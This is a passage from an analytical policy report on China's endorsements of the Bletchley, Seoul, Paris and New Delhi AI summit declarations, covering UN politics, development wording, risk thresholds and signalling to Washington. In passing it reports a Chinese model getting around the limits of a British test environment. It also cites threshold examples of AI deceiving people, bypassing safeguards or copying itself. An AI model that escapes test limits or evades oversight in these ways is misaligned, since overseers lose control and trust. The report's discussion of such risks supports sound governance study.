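Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, where most members are developing countries, and China often has their support. In July 2025, China's ambassador in Geneva spoke for more than 70 countries in a UN Human Rights Council discussion, according to Xinhua's *China speaks for over 70 countries on promoting accessibility through AI* (2025). A year later, Uruguay addressed the Global Dialogue on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries (Group of 77, 2026). At the Seoul ministers' meeting, by comparison, the United States and its allies made up about half of the countries that endorsed the text.

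The UN also cannot easily leave China out. A summit host chooses its guests and can hold a smaller session without some of them, as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley and the two hosts did for the leaders' session at Seoul. The Geneva dialogue was open to every UN member, and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first dedicated meeting of all members on AI governance. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), delivered at the dialogue's launch, Ma made China's objection to smaller groups explicit, warning that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

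Some evidence suggests that China will accept more on safety inside the UN than outside it. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, China co-sponsored an American resolution in the General Assembly on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Concordia AI noted that the resolution covered testing and evaluation and letting third parties report misuse of AI, as well as digital divides. Safety testing and American authorship therefore did not deter China that spring. But the Seoul text differs from the resolution in content as well as setting, because it included ministers' plans to define risk thresholds. China had also already endorsed a safety declaration outside the UN, at Bletchley.

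The American government has since turned against a leading role for the UN. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. China therefore has less competition for influence in the UN's AI bodies. However, it has become harder for a summit host to include UN-centred language if it wants both countries to endorse the declaration.

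### What China gains from development wording

Development language supports China's case against American restrictions on technology exports. In its 2023 initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The capacity-building resolution calls more gently for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. A country that cannot freely buy advanced American chips can cite that phrase, and other governments can accept it without naming the United States.

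China may also gain commercially. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the popularity of free Chinese models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Training programmes and shared infrastructure could help create that dependence. She thought the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, but wanted to see more countries join before calling it a success. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argued in the same forum that China's promises probably matter most to countries without leading AI companies, which are most of the world. She also thought China's claim to be a developing country was becoming harder to believe.

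None of these benefits depends heavily on a summit declaration, since China can offer training and sell its products whether or not a non-binding text encourages it. So although China welcomes development wording, that wording is unlikely to persuade it to endorse a declaration containing something it strongly dislikes.

### Both kinds of wording in the four texts

The table counts the usual terms in each declaration, leaving out the lists of endorsers, and notes whether the UN has a leading role.

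| Wording | Bletchley 2023 (endorsed) | Seoul ministers 2024 (not endorsed) | Paris 2025 (endorsed) | New Delhi 2026 (endorsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "United Nations" or "UN" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Leading role for the UN in AI governance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sustainable Development Goals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Developing countries" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Capacity-building | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Digital divides | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

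China does not need UN-centred language to endorse a declaration. Only the Paris text has such language, and China endorsed two texts without it. In the Bletchley text published by the UK government, the UN appears only in the full name of the Sustainable Development Goals. The Seoul ministerial statement mentions a Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, as part of the existing law on such weapons. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text gives the UN a role in governing AI.

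The Paris text, which the digital policy site Digital Watch reproduces with its signatories, comes closest to what China asks for. The signatories acknowledged General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, and reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN dialogue and the scientific panel. They also stressed "the need and urgency to narrow the inequalities and assist developing countries" in AI capacity-building. The General Assembly resolution that China had led seven months earlier uses the same words, except for "disparities" instead of "inequalities". The drafters very probably copied the passage from it. Any of the resolution's many co-sponsors could have suggested the wording, but Chinese officials would have recognised it as their own.

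Even so, the Chinese government does not seem to have given the UN wording as its reason for signing. The day after the summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China's signature showed its commitment to promoting AI development and governance (Cao, 2025, *China pursues AI development benefiting all*). The newspaper, not the spokesman, made the connection with the UN resolution. It is also impossible to tell from the summits whether UN-centred language is enough to secure China's endorsement, because Paris is the only case.

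The New Delhi declaration is the clearest evidence that China can endorse a text that leaves out the UN. It does not mention the UN's scientific panel or Global Dialogue, although the dialogue was less than five months away. DFRLab found the omission "particularly striking". The Council of the European Union's draft of 10 February had already left the UN out, so this was not a last-minute cut that China might have missed.

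India may have left the UN out to keep the United States on the list of endorsers, though this is a guess. TIME reported that Kratsios repeated in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and the American government endorsed the declaration. According to I-AIIG, Chen told the plenary that China would work with all countries to implement the UN resolution on capacity-building and would support AI development in poorer countries. China could state its position in his speech and still endorse a text that left it out.

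Much of the New Delhi text is about making AI affordable and available, despite its zeros for the usual diplomatic terms on development. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers recognised the importance of access to AI resources for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". The Carnegie Endowment observed that the summit prioritised questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had not, such as who controls the resources on which AI depends.

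All four texts therefore contain development language, judged by their subject matter rather than their exact terms. China may require such language, but every summit declaration so far has included it, so no case shows whether China would endorse a declaration without it. Development language is not enough to secure China's endorsement, because the Seoul text includes it and China did not endorse that text.

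The Seoul ministers also promised more on development than the governments at Bletchley, which had only welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". The ministers committed to AI education and capacity-building that would help close divides between countries. They recognised a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries, and wanted those countries to take part in discussions on using AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals. If China's endorsement depended on the strength of such promises, China should have preferred the Seoul text to the Bletchley one.

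### The balance between development and safety

The explanation could still hold if China judges a declaration as a whole and withholds its endorsement when safety dominates the text, even if a few sentences address developing countries. The Seoul text puts its section on safety first and returns to safety at the end, while most of the New Delhi text is about using and spreading AI.

Counting words gives a rough measure of this balance. In the estimates below, all the words in a paragraph or bullet point count towards the category of its main subject. Safety covers risks, security, testing and oversight. Development covers access to AI, shared benefits, skills, capacity-building and divides between countries. Paragraphs mainly about other subjects, such as innovation, energy, jobs or the summit itself, count only towards the total. The totals exclude titles, footnotes and lists of countries.

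| Measure | Bletchley 2023 (endorsed) | Seoul ministers 2024 (not endorsed) | Paris 2025 (endorsed) | New Delhi 2026 (endorsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,140 | 1,720 | 790 | 890 |
| Share on safety | 67% | 51% | 11% | 11% |
| Share on development | 8% | 16% | 25% | 42% |

The last three summits fit the reply well. China did not endorse the declaration when safety took up three times as much of the text as development, and did endorse when development took up more than safety. Bletchley does not fit, because China endorsed its declaration even though it has the largest share of text on safety and the smallest on development.

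Another reader would classify some paragraphs differently. The largest doubtful paragraph, in the Bletchley text, covers international cooperation on risks but also innovation and regulation. Without it, Bletchley's share on safety falls to about 50%. A Bletchley paragraph on the opportunities of AI could also count as development because it mentions the Sustainable Development Goals, which would raise the development share to about 18%. With both changes, the Bletchley and Seoul texts have almost the same balance of safety and development, so that balance cannot explain China's opposite decisions on them.

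China might have become more demanding after Bletchley. In November 2023 an invitation to the first summit was valuable in itself, and by May 2024 China may have been less willing to endorse a text that was mainly about safety. But China had published its requests on the UN and development before it endorsed the Bletchley text, and its support for the American resolution in March 2024 shows that it would still back a text on safe AI. A rule that applies only after Bletchley also needs independent evidence, because it excludes the one summit that contradicts it. A Chinese official's complaint in the spring of 2024 about the balance of the Seoul draft would help, but none is known.

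Chinese leaders have also begun to talk more about safety. In his 2026 speech, Xi put it second among his four main points and spoke of preventing "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI. She thought Beijing was paying more attention because Chinese models were approaching the most advanced ones, but was unsure whether it would act.

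The word counts also weight a general warning about risk the same as a plan to address it. Governments at Bletchley mostly agreed to study the dangers of frontier AI, while the Seoul ministers wanted proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

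## Risk thresholds and outside testing of AI models

The plan for risk thresholds was the part of the Seoul Ministerial Statement that would have affected AI developers most directly. A government willing to warn about dangerous AI at Bletchley might still have hesitated to help decide how dangerous a model can become before its developer has to act. This explanation holds that China stays off declarations containing a threshold-style commitment, meaning a promise to define risk thresholds or to have models tested against them. It doesn't assume that China dislikes safety language in general.

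### What the Seoul ministers agreed to do

In the AI Seoul Summit text, the ministers first recognised their own countries' role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available". That description seems to exclude a model that a company uses only internally.

The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", which are tests by someone other than the developer. This applied only to models from their own countries that could pose severe risks. The ministers did not say who should run these tests, so a government institute, a university or a private firm could qualify. They also did not ask any country to admit foreign testers.

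Governments would identify the risk thresholds together with companies, researchers and civil society. They might consider a model's capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how people could misuse it. The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

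The ministers wanted AI safety institutes to write testing guidelines together and to share good practice and, "as appropriate", the datasets they use for testing. Countries without such an institute could take part through "other relevant institutions". The ministers also had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

The statement uses cautious verbs throughout, such as "recognize", "acknowledge" and "plan". The UK government went further, announcing that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement applies the word "shared" to values, goals and intentions, but never to thresholds. A Chinese official could therefore have read the plan as a loose research programme or, given the British description, as a first step towards common limits on AI development.

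### A threshold for help with biological weapons

Thresholds can measure computation, risk or capability. A compute threshold applies once a developer has used a certain amount of computation to train a model. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from a European think tank, cites the examples of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in an American executive order. A risk threshold limits the probability of harm. For instance, American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A capability threshold applies once a model can do a specific dangerous thing.

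The Seoul ministers planned to work on both risk levels and capabilities, but they published no numbers. Their example of a non-state actor seeking a biological weapon shows what setting those numbers would have involved. The figures below are invented.

Suppose evaluators recruit 200 people with some training in biology and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups may use the internet, and one may also use the model with its safeguards switched off, because the threshold concerns the risk without safeguards. Everyone attempts a harmless task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one, and specialists mark the results without knowing who had the model. If 10% of the internet-only group succeed, a 14% success rate in the other group would mean the model added four percentage points, while a 40% rate would mean it added thirty. With a threshold of twenty points, the model would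 count as severely dangerous without safeguards only in the second case.

The developer would probably run the study first, and an outside evaluator, such as a national AI safety institute, would check or repeat it. If the model crossed the threshold, the developer would add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and the evaluator would try to defeat them. The developer would have to restrict the model or hold it back only if the remaining risk was severe.

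The ministers did not spell out that last step. The companies that joined the voluntary pledge at Seoul went further, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described their thresholds as points "beyond which they won't release their models". Somebody would also have to choose the twenty points, and the experts quoted by the OECD acknowledged that thresholds depend on value judgements about how safe is safe enough. A government could therefore accept the method and still object to other countries choosing the number.

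### Thresholds and testing in the four declarations

| Content | Bletchley 2023 (endorsed) | Seoul ministers 2024 (not endorsed) | Paris 2025 (endorsed) | New Delhi 2026 (endorsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plan to identify risk thresholds | No | Yes | No | No |
| Testing of frontier models | Mainly by developers | By developers and outsiders | No plan | No plan |
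| Deadline for proposals | No | Before the Paris summit | No | No |

China's record matches the second row. It endorsed the three declarations that had no plan for risk thresholds and did not endorse the one that did.

Bletchley is the most useful comparison because its language about danger was at least as strong as Seoul's. The governments there warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). They said developers had a strong responsibility to test their models, but did not set out to decide which results would be unacceptable. China could therefore agree that frontier AI might be catastrophic without agreeing on what to do when a particular model became too dangerous.

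The safety-testing statement from Bletchley's second day does not add another case, because Britain decided which countries to list.

### What became of the threshold plan

The governments that endorsed the Seoul statement do not appear to have published any joint threshold proposals before or at the Paris summit. CFG had urged them to agree in Paris that international thresholds were needed and to adopt interim ones, but the Paris declaration contained neither commitment. The interim thresholds would have combined a compute limit with warning signs such as a model's ability to help synthesise biological material or to self-replicate.

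Instead, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together at the summit to discuss thresholds. The experts included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. Some participants warned that frontier AI is too new, and has too many uses, for anyone to estimate its risks as aviation regulators do. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. The discussion ended with open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

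France gave the Paris summit a broader agenda, with more emphasis on investment and innovation. Companies had to present their safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for them, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 campaigners were still asking governments to coordinate on enforceable limits for AI.

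Companies did more than governments. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), developers promised to publish frameworks for severe risks by the Paris summit. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic published frameworks with thresholds, and the OECD's experts noticed that these often covered the same dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting autonomously.

The Seoul plan lapsed, so the 27 countries that endorsed it gave up almost nothing, and China would have given up almost nothing by joining them. Chinese officials couldn't have known in May 2024 that it would lapse, so they may still have thought the plan harmful. Nobody ever had a finished set of thresholds to put to China, and its answer would have been far more informative than its absence from the list of endorsers.

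### Why China might have held back

All four of the motives below are inferences, although some of the facts behind them are documented.

China may have worried that testing would reveal its models' capabilities and weaknesses. The Seoul text gives little support for this inference, since each government would promote tests of its own developers' models and share datasets only where it thought fit. China does let its own regulators test developers' models. Developers must register public chatbots and image generators and give regulators access before release, according to Concordia AI, which counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. But those tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and commercial violations, not weapons.

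Secrecy is also hard to maintain for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain could evidently test a Chinese model even though China had never endorsed the Seoul plan.

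China might have been less concerned about the tests than about who would write the criteria. According to CSIS, the day before the ministers met, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent, without China, for their AI safety institutes to cooperate as a network. The ministers then affirmed the "unique role" of such institutes and planned to write testing guidelines through them. These events and China's opposition to "exclusive groups" in AI governance are documented, but the connection between them is an inference.

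The inference is reasonable, though China would have had a better chance of influencing the criteria by joining. Kenya and Saudi Arabia were not among the ten countries either, and both endorsed the ministers' statement.

A third possible motive is protecting Chinese developers from limits. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggested that Beijing could see red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to strengthen the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. Singer's inference was about why a later pledge by Chinese companies put less emphasis on red lines than the pledge companies made in Seoul, not why the government stayed off the ministers' list.

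Thresholds could also be harder for Chinese developers to meet than for American ones. In the biological example, a company that offers its model only through its own website can stay below the limit by adding a filter, but if a company publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter. A strict threshold might therefore stop an open-weight release while allowing a closed model with the same abilities. However, the ministers' plan created no legal duty, and China did not prevent Zhipu AI from joining a stricter company pledge the day before.

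The last possibility is that approval in Beijing took too long. China had cleared the Bletchley text in time, but a text with plans for testing may have needed the agreement of more departments. Singer and colleagues name the cyberspace regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry as jointly shaping Chinese AI rules. China also had no national AI safety institute in May 2024. Several Chinese groups seemed to compete for the role over the following months, and the official body appeared only in February 2025. No one has shown that the lack of an institute delayed the decision.

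This would also help explain why China didn't sign later. By the time it had a body that could take part in the work, the deadline for the threshold proposals had arrived and the plan had lapsed.

### Similar ideas inside China

Chinese officials and scientists were discussing limits on dangerous AI before the Seoul summit. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for stronger evaluation over AI's whole life cycle, so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that warns about catastrophic AI. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang described human control as a red line, according to Concordia AI. Two months later, at a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines, including help with weapons development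 and AI that copies itself. The Seoul ministers later chose two similar examples.

Four months after Seoul, a Chinese government body adopted the basic idea of the Seoul plan. In September 2024, the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The framework proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reach a certain threshold. It also covers the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, and a future in which AI copies itself and competes with humans for control. It does not bind companies or give a number for the threshold.

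A September 2025 revision of the framework added coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a scheme for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The revision also introduced the principle of "preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported. The committee issued a third version in September 2026, according to Concordia AI.

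Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the 2025 version, argues that annual updates to the framework let the regulator keep its influence without rushing into more binding rules. A government that wants this flexibility at home might be wary of promising other countries that it will set risk thresholds by a fixed date, even in a non-binding text.

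#### Company promises and the Chinese safety institute

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, agreed to a set of AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry. According to Singer, the commitments resemble the Seoul companies' pledge closely enough, sometimes word for word, to suggest direct inspiration. Both include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make models misbehave, and openness about what models can do. The Seoul pledge centres on identifying risk thresholds, or red lines, and on what to do if a model reaches them, while the Chinese commitments deal more with data security and open-source models.

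Chinese companies could also join the international pledge, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, did so on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), made its first public appearance in Paris too. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leaders say it has government support, but Singer and colleagues found its exact relationship with the government unclear. It mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

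At its launch, CnAISDA called on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might be catastrophic. Only the English version of the document appears to endorse the Seoul idea. The Chinese version mentions red lines and early warnings but has no word for "thresholds". The translator may have made the English more specific. CnAISDA also wanted the United Nations to be the central platform for discussing risks, with the institutes in a supporting role, whereas the Seoul ministers had relied mainly on institutes and on cooperation with companies and researchers.

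#### Newer rules and DeepSeek's thresholds

By 2026, Chinese authorities were writing more detailed rules. Guidelines published that May require developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. The Straits Times adds that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent bodies testing open models. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has also planned standards for testing agents.

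Much of this concerns more ordinary risks than those discussed in Seoul. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 covers problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A draft standard described in China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* grades AI applications, whereas a Seoul-style threshold would apply to a model's dangerous abilities.

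Chinese researchers have tested models for those abilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) updated the laboratory's assessment of frontier models.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Seoul plan came from a company, DeepSeek. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on four severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

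DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each risk, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
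| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red line |

DeepSeek tests its models without the filters it uses on its website, because the published weights do not include those filters. It will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable.

A model that could help make a biological weapon would therefore face conditions similar to those in the worked example. But DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model with the same biological knowledge could move from L2 to L1 after another company releases a stronger one. The policy sets thresholds but makes little provision for outside testing. The ethics committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, who invite outside experts when they think it necessary.

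These developments make it hard to argue that China objected to thresholds in principle. It may still have disliked criteria written by others, since Chinese bodies wrote all of these rules. The government may also not have been ready in May 2024. Two months after Seoul, the Communist Party's leadership made a system for overseeing AI safety a national priority, and TC260 issued its first framework two months after that. Endorsing the Seoul text would have committed China on a subject that its leaders were about to settle at home.

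### Why one summit cannot isolate the effect

Thresholds match China's decisions perfectly, but the match depends on a single case, Seoul. That summit had other unique features, such as the phrase "shared values" and a leaders' declaration agreed without China. Comparing the four summits therefore can't separate the effect of thresholds from the effects of these other features.

Other governments' decisions are of limited help in explaining China's, because no government that endorsed the plan had leading developers at home but no place in the new network of institutes. The United States endorsed it even though it had the most frontier developers to protect, so a strong AI industry was not enough to make a government refuse. But American officials had helped to develop safety testing and could expect to influence the criteria. For most of the other endorsers, thresholds would have applied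 to few or no domestic companies.

The French and Indian declarations did not include thresholds, so China's endorsements in Paris and New Delhi show only that it accepts texts without them. To test whether thresholds affect China's decision, a host would need to propose a threshold plan and give China a full part in drafting it. If China still stayed away, the plan itself would be the likely reason. If China endorsed it, then probably either China had objected at Seoul to who was in charge, or it had no objection and the text came too early for Beijing.

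## Signals to Washington

American officials can also see whether China is on a declaration's list of endorsers. The United States is China's main rival in AI, and its government decides which advanced American chips Chinese developers may buy. China might therefore care less about a declaration's contents than about what American officials will conclude from its decision to endorse or refuse.

Signalling means acting so that another government draws a conclusion about one's intentions. China would be signalling if it endorsed a declaration to convince American officials that it wanted to cooperate on AI, or declined to endorse one to show them that it was angry about chip restrictions.

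### What would count as a signal

A government can react to another without trying to send it a message. If new US chip restrictions annoyed Chinese officials so much that they lost interest in a summit, the restrictions would have influenced their decision, but the officials would not have been signaling anything to Washington.

A government can also contrast itself with the United States to impress other countries. When China endorses a text on inclusive AI that the United States has refused, its intended audience may be countries such as Kenya or Indonesia, and in that case it hardly matters whether Washington notices.

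A signal also has to change what its audience believes, which is difficult when sending it requires little sacrifice. As an example with invented figures, suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China is serious about cooperating on AI safety. They expect a serious China to endorse a mild declaration 95% of the time and an insincere China to endorse it 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an endorsement raises their estimate only to 53%. Now suppose the declaration required a major concession, such as letting foreign experts test Chinese models, and officials expected a serious China to endorse it 95% of the time but an insincere China to do so only 20% of the time. An endorsement would then raise their estimate to 83%.

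China's absence from a mild declaration is more informative than its endorsement. In the first example, an insincere China is three times as likely as a serious one to be absent, so its absence would lower the estimated probability that China is serious from 50% to 25%. American officials could therefore have learned more from China's answer at Seoul than at the other three summits, provided they understood it as a deliberate choice.

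If China endorsed or refused a declaration to send Washington a signal, someone there should have been able to notice and interpret the choice, and China should have given something up by making it. China should also have known the American position before deciding, or been able to predict it, because that position affects the message. Endorsing alongside the United States looks like cooperation, while endorsing after an American refusal can look like a challenge.

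### Neither following nor opposing the United States

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Paris 2025 | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
| New Delhi 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

If China followed the United States, it would have endorsed the Seoul declaration but not the Paris one. If it did the opposite of the United States, it would not have endorsed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi. Each rule is right about two of the four summits, the same as a coin toss would average. Predicting that China always endorses would have been right three times, without any information about American policy. Neither country endorsed at the 2026 summit on military AI, a combination missing from the table.

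It is harder to test a more flexible rule, that China sides with the United States when relations are good and opposes it when relations are bad. The two governments were usually cooperating on some subjects and quarrelling over others, so an analyst who already knows what China did can nearly always describe the relationship in a way that fits.

### Chip controls and a leaders' meeting around Bletchley

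On 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the Bletchley summit opened, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy, according to *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023).

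The two governments were also working towards a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which took place in California on 15 November. In Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the two leaders. At the meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI.

China's endorsement of the Bletchley declaration is the best example of a friendly signal to Washington. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the chip restrictions, shared the stage with the Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui. China could safely expect the United States to endorse a British text on AI safety. The two countries had not yet held official AI talks, so signing the same declaration was one of the few ways to show that such talks might be worthwhile.

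China also complained at Bletchley, but it did so in Wu's speech. He said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took as a reference to the chip restrictions. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which benefits Chinese developers. China could therefore object to American policy and still endorse the declaration on the same day.

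Drexel didn't think the endorsement showed the two countries growing closer. He told Henshall that the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China", particularly over AI. He added that American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and biological risks. If that view was widespread in Washington, a gesture of goodwill that required little of China would not have changed many minds.

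China had other possible reasons to endorse the Bletchley Declaration. Drexel suggested that taking part in safety discussions might give it time to develop its own AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons despite their terrible relations, because both wanted the result. If China shared the declaration's concerns, it had a reason to endorse it even if American officials took no notice.

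### Talks in Geneva a week before Seoul

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit opened. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The dialogue had not met again by late 2025, according to Concordia AI.

China's absence from the list of countries endorsing the Seoul ministers' statement could have been an unfriendly signal to Washington. The United States had endorsed the leaders' declaration on 21 May, so China could be almost certain that the Americans would endorse the ministers' statement the next day. American officials were also listed as participants and could see which countries had not endorsed it.

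China gave no public reason for its absence from the list of signatories. American officials could not tell from the list whether China was protesting against chip restrictions, disliked the plan for risk thresholds or had run out of time. Its absence was therefore not much use as a signal to Washington, unless China explained it privately.

China has been much clearer when it wanted to punish the United States by withdrawing cooperation. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, less than two months after the Seoul summit, it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Both times it announced the suspension and named the cause.

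The two countries also co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations that spring and summer. If China had wanted to show it was withdrawing from AI cooperation with the United States, it probably would not have accepted American support for its resolution less than six weeks after the Seoul summit.

China may have meant to send American officials a narrower signal, that it would not join testing arrangements run by the United States and its allies while the United States restricted China's access to chips. None of the Americans who attended the Geneva talks seems to have said publicly whether the Chinese side mentioned the Seoul text.

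### The American refusal in Paris

By February 2025, Donald Trump had been president again for three weeks. His government had just raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and China had retaliated. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that made shares of Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, fall 17%.

Vice President JD Vance explained the American position in a speech at the summit on 11 February, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and insisting that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The American government reportedly also disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment (CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*). Britain refused to sign for different reasons, complaining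 that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security.

None of these reasons concerned China's position on the text. But Vance attacked China without naming it, warning that countries that partnered with authoritarian regimes for cheap technology risked "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was trying to influence governments that might buy Chinese technology. The Chinese press soon addressed many of those governments about the United States.

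#### How China Daily used the American absence

Two days after the summit, the state-owned newspaper China Daily noted in the opening sentence of a front-page article in its global edition that the United States was missing from the pledge on inclusive AI. Cao, who wrote the article, attributed to analysts the view that China's own Global AI Governance Initiative had "greater relevance" as a result. The article described the American approach to AI as "America first" and reported that the United States would not open its technology to everyone.

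The rest of the article was mainly about what China could offer. Yasir Habib Khan, a Pakistani analyst, praised the opportunities for developing countries and China's emphasis on those countries controlling their own data and technology. Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued that DeepSeek's success had weakened the idea that only the American model could produce progress.

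The article appeals to other audiences by contrasting China with Washington. An English-language newspaper for foreign readers is a good way to reach people in Pakistan or Kenya, but an odd way to reassure or warn the American government, which China can contact directly. In the remarks the article quotes, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did not mention the United States.

The article is also weak evidence about why China signed, because state media would have had good reason to use the American refusal even if China had approved the text weeks earlier.

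#### Which government decided first

It is unclear whether China decided to sign the Paris declaration before or after the United States decided to refuse. Nobody has published the date when Beijing approved the text. Vance spoke on the day the hosts released the declaration, but negotiators had settled most of the wording by the end of January. Chinese officials may have heard about the American objections during the negotiations, or guessed from the new administration's politics that it would refuse.

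China would probably have endorsed the declaration even if the United States had not refused to. The declaration gave the UN a leading role, used wording from China's own resolution and promoted a conference in Shanghai. The American refusal clearly made endorsement more useful to China, but showing that it changed China's decision would require evidence that China had been undecided, or had planned to stay away, until it learned of the refusal.

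### The truce around New Delhi

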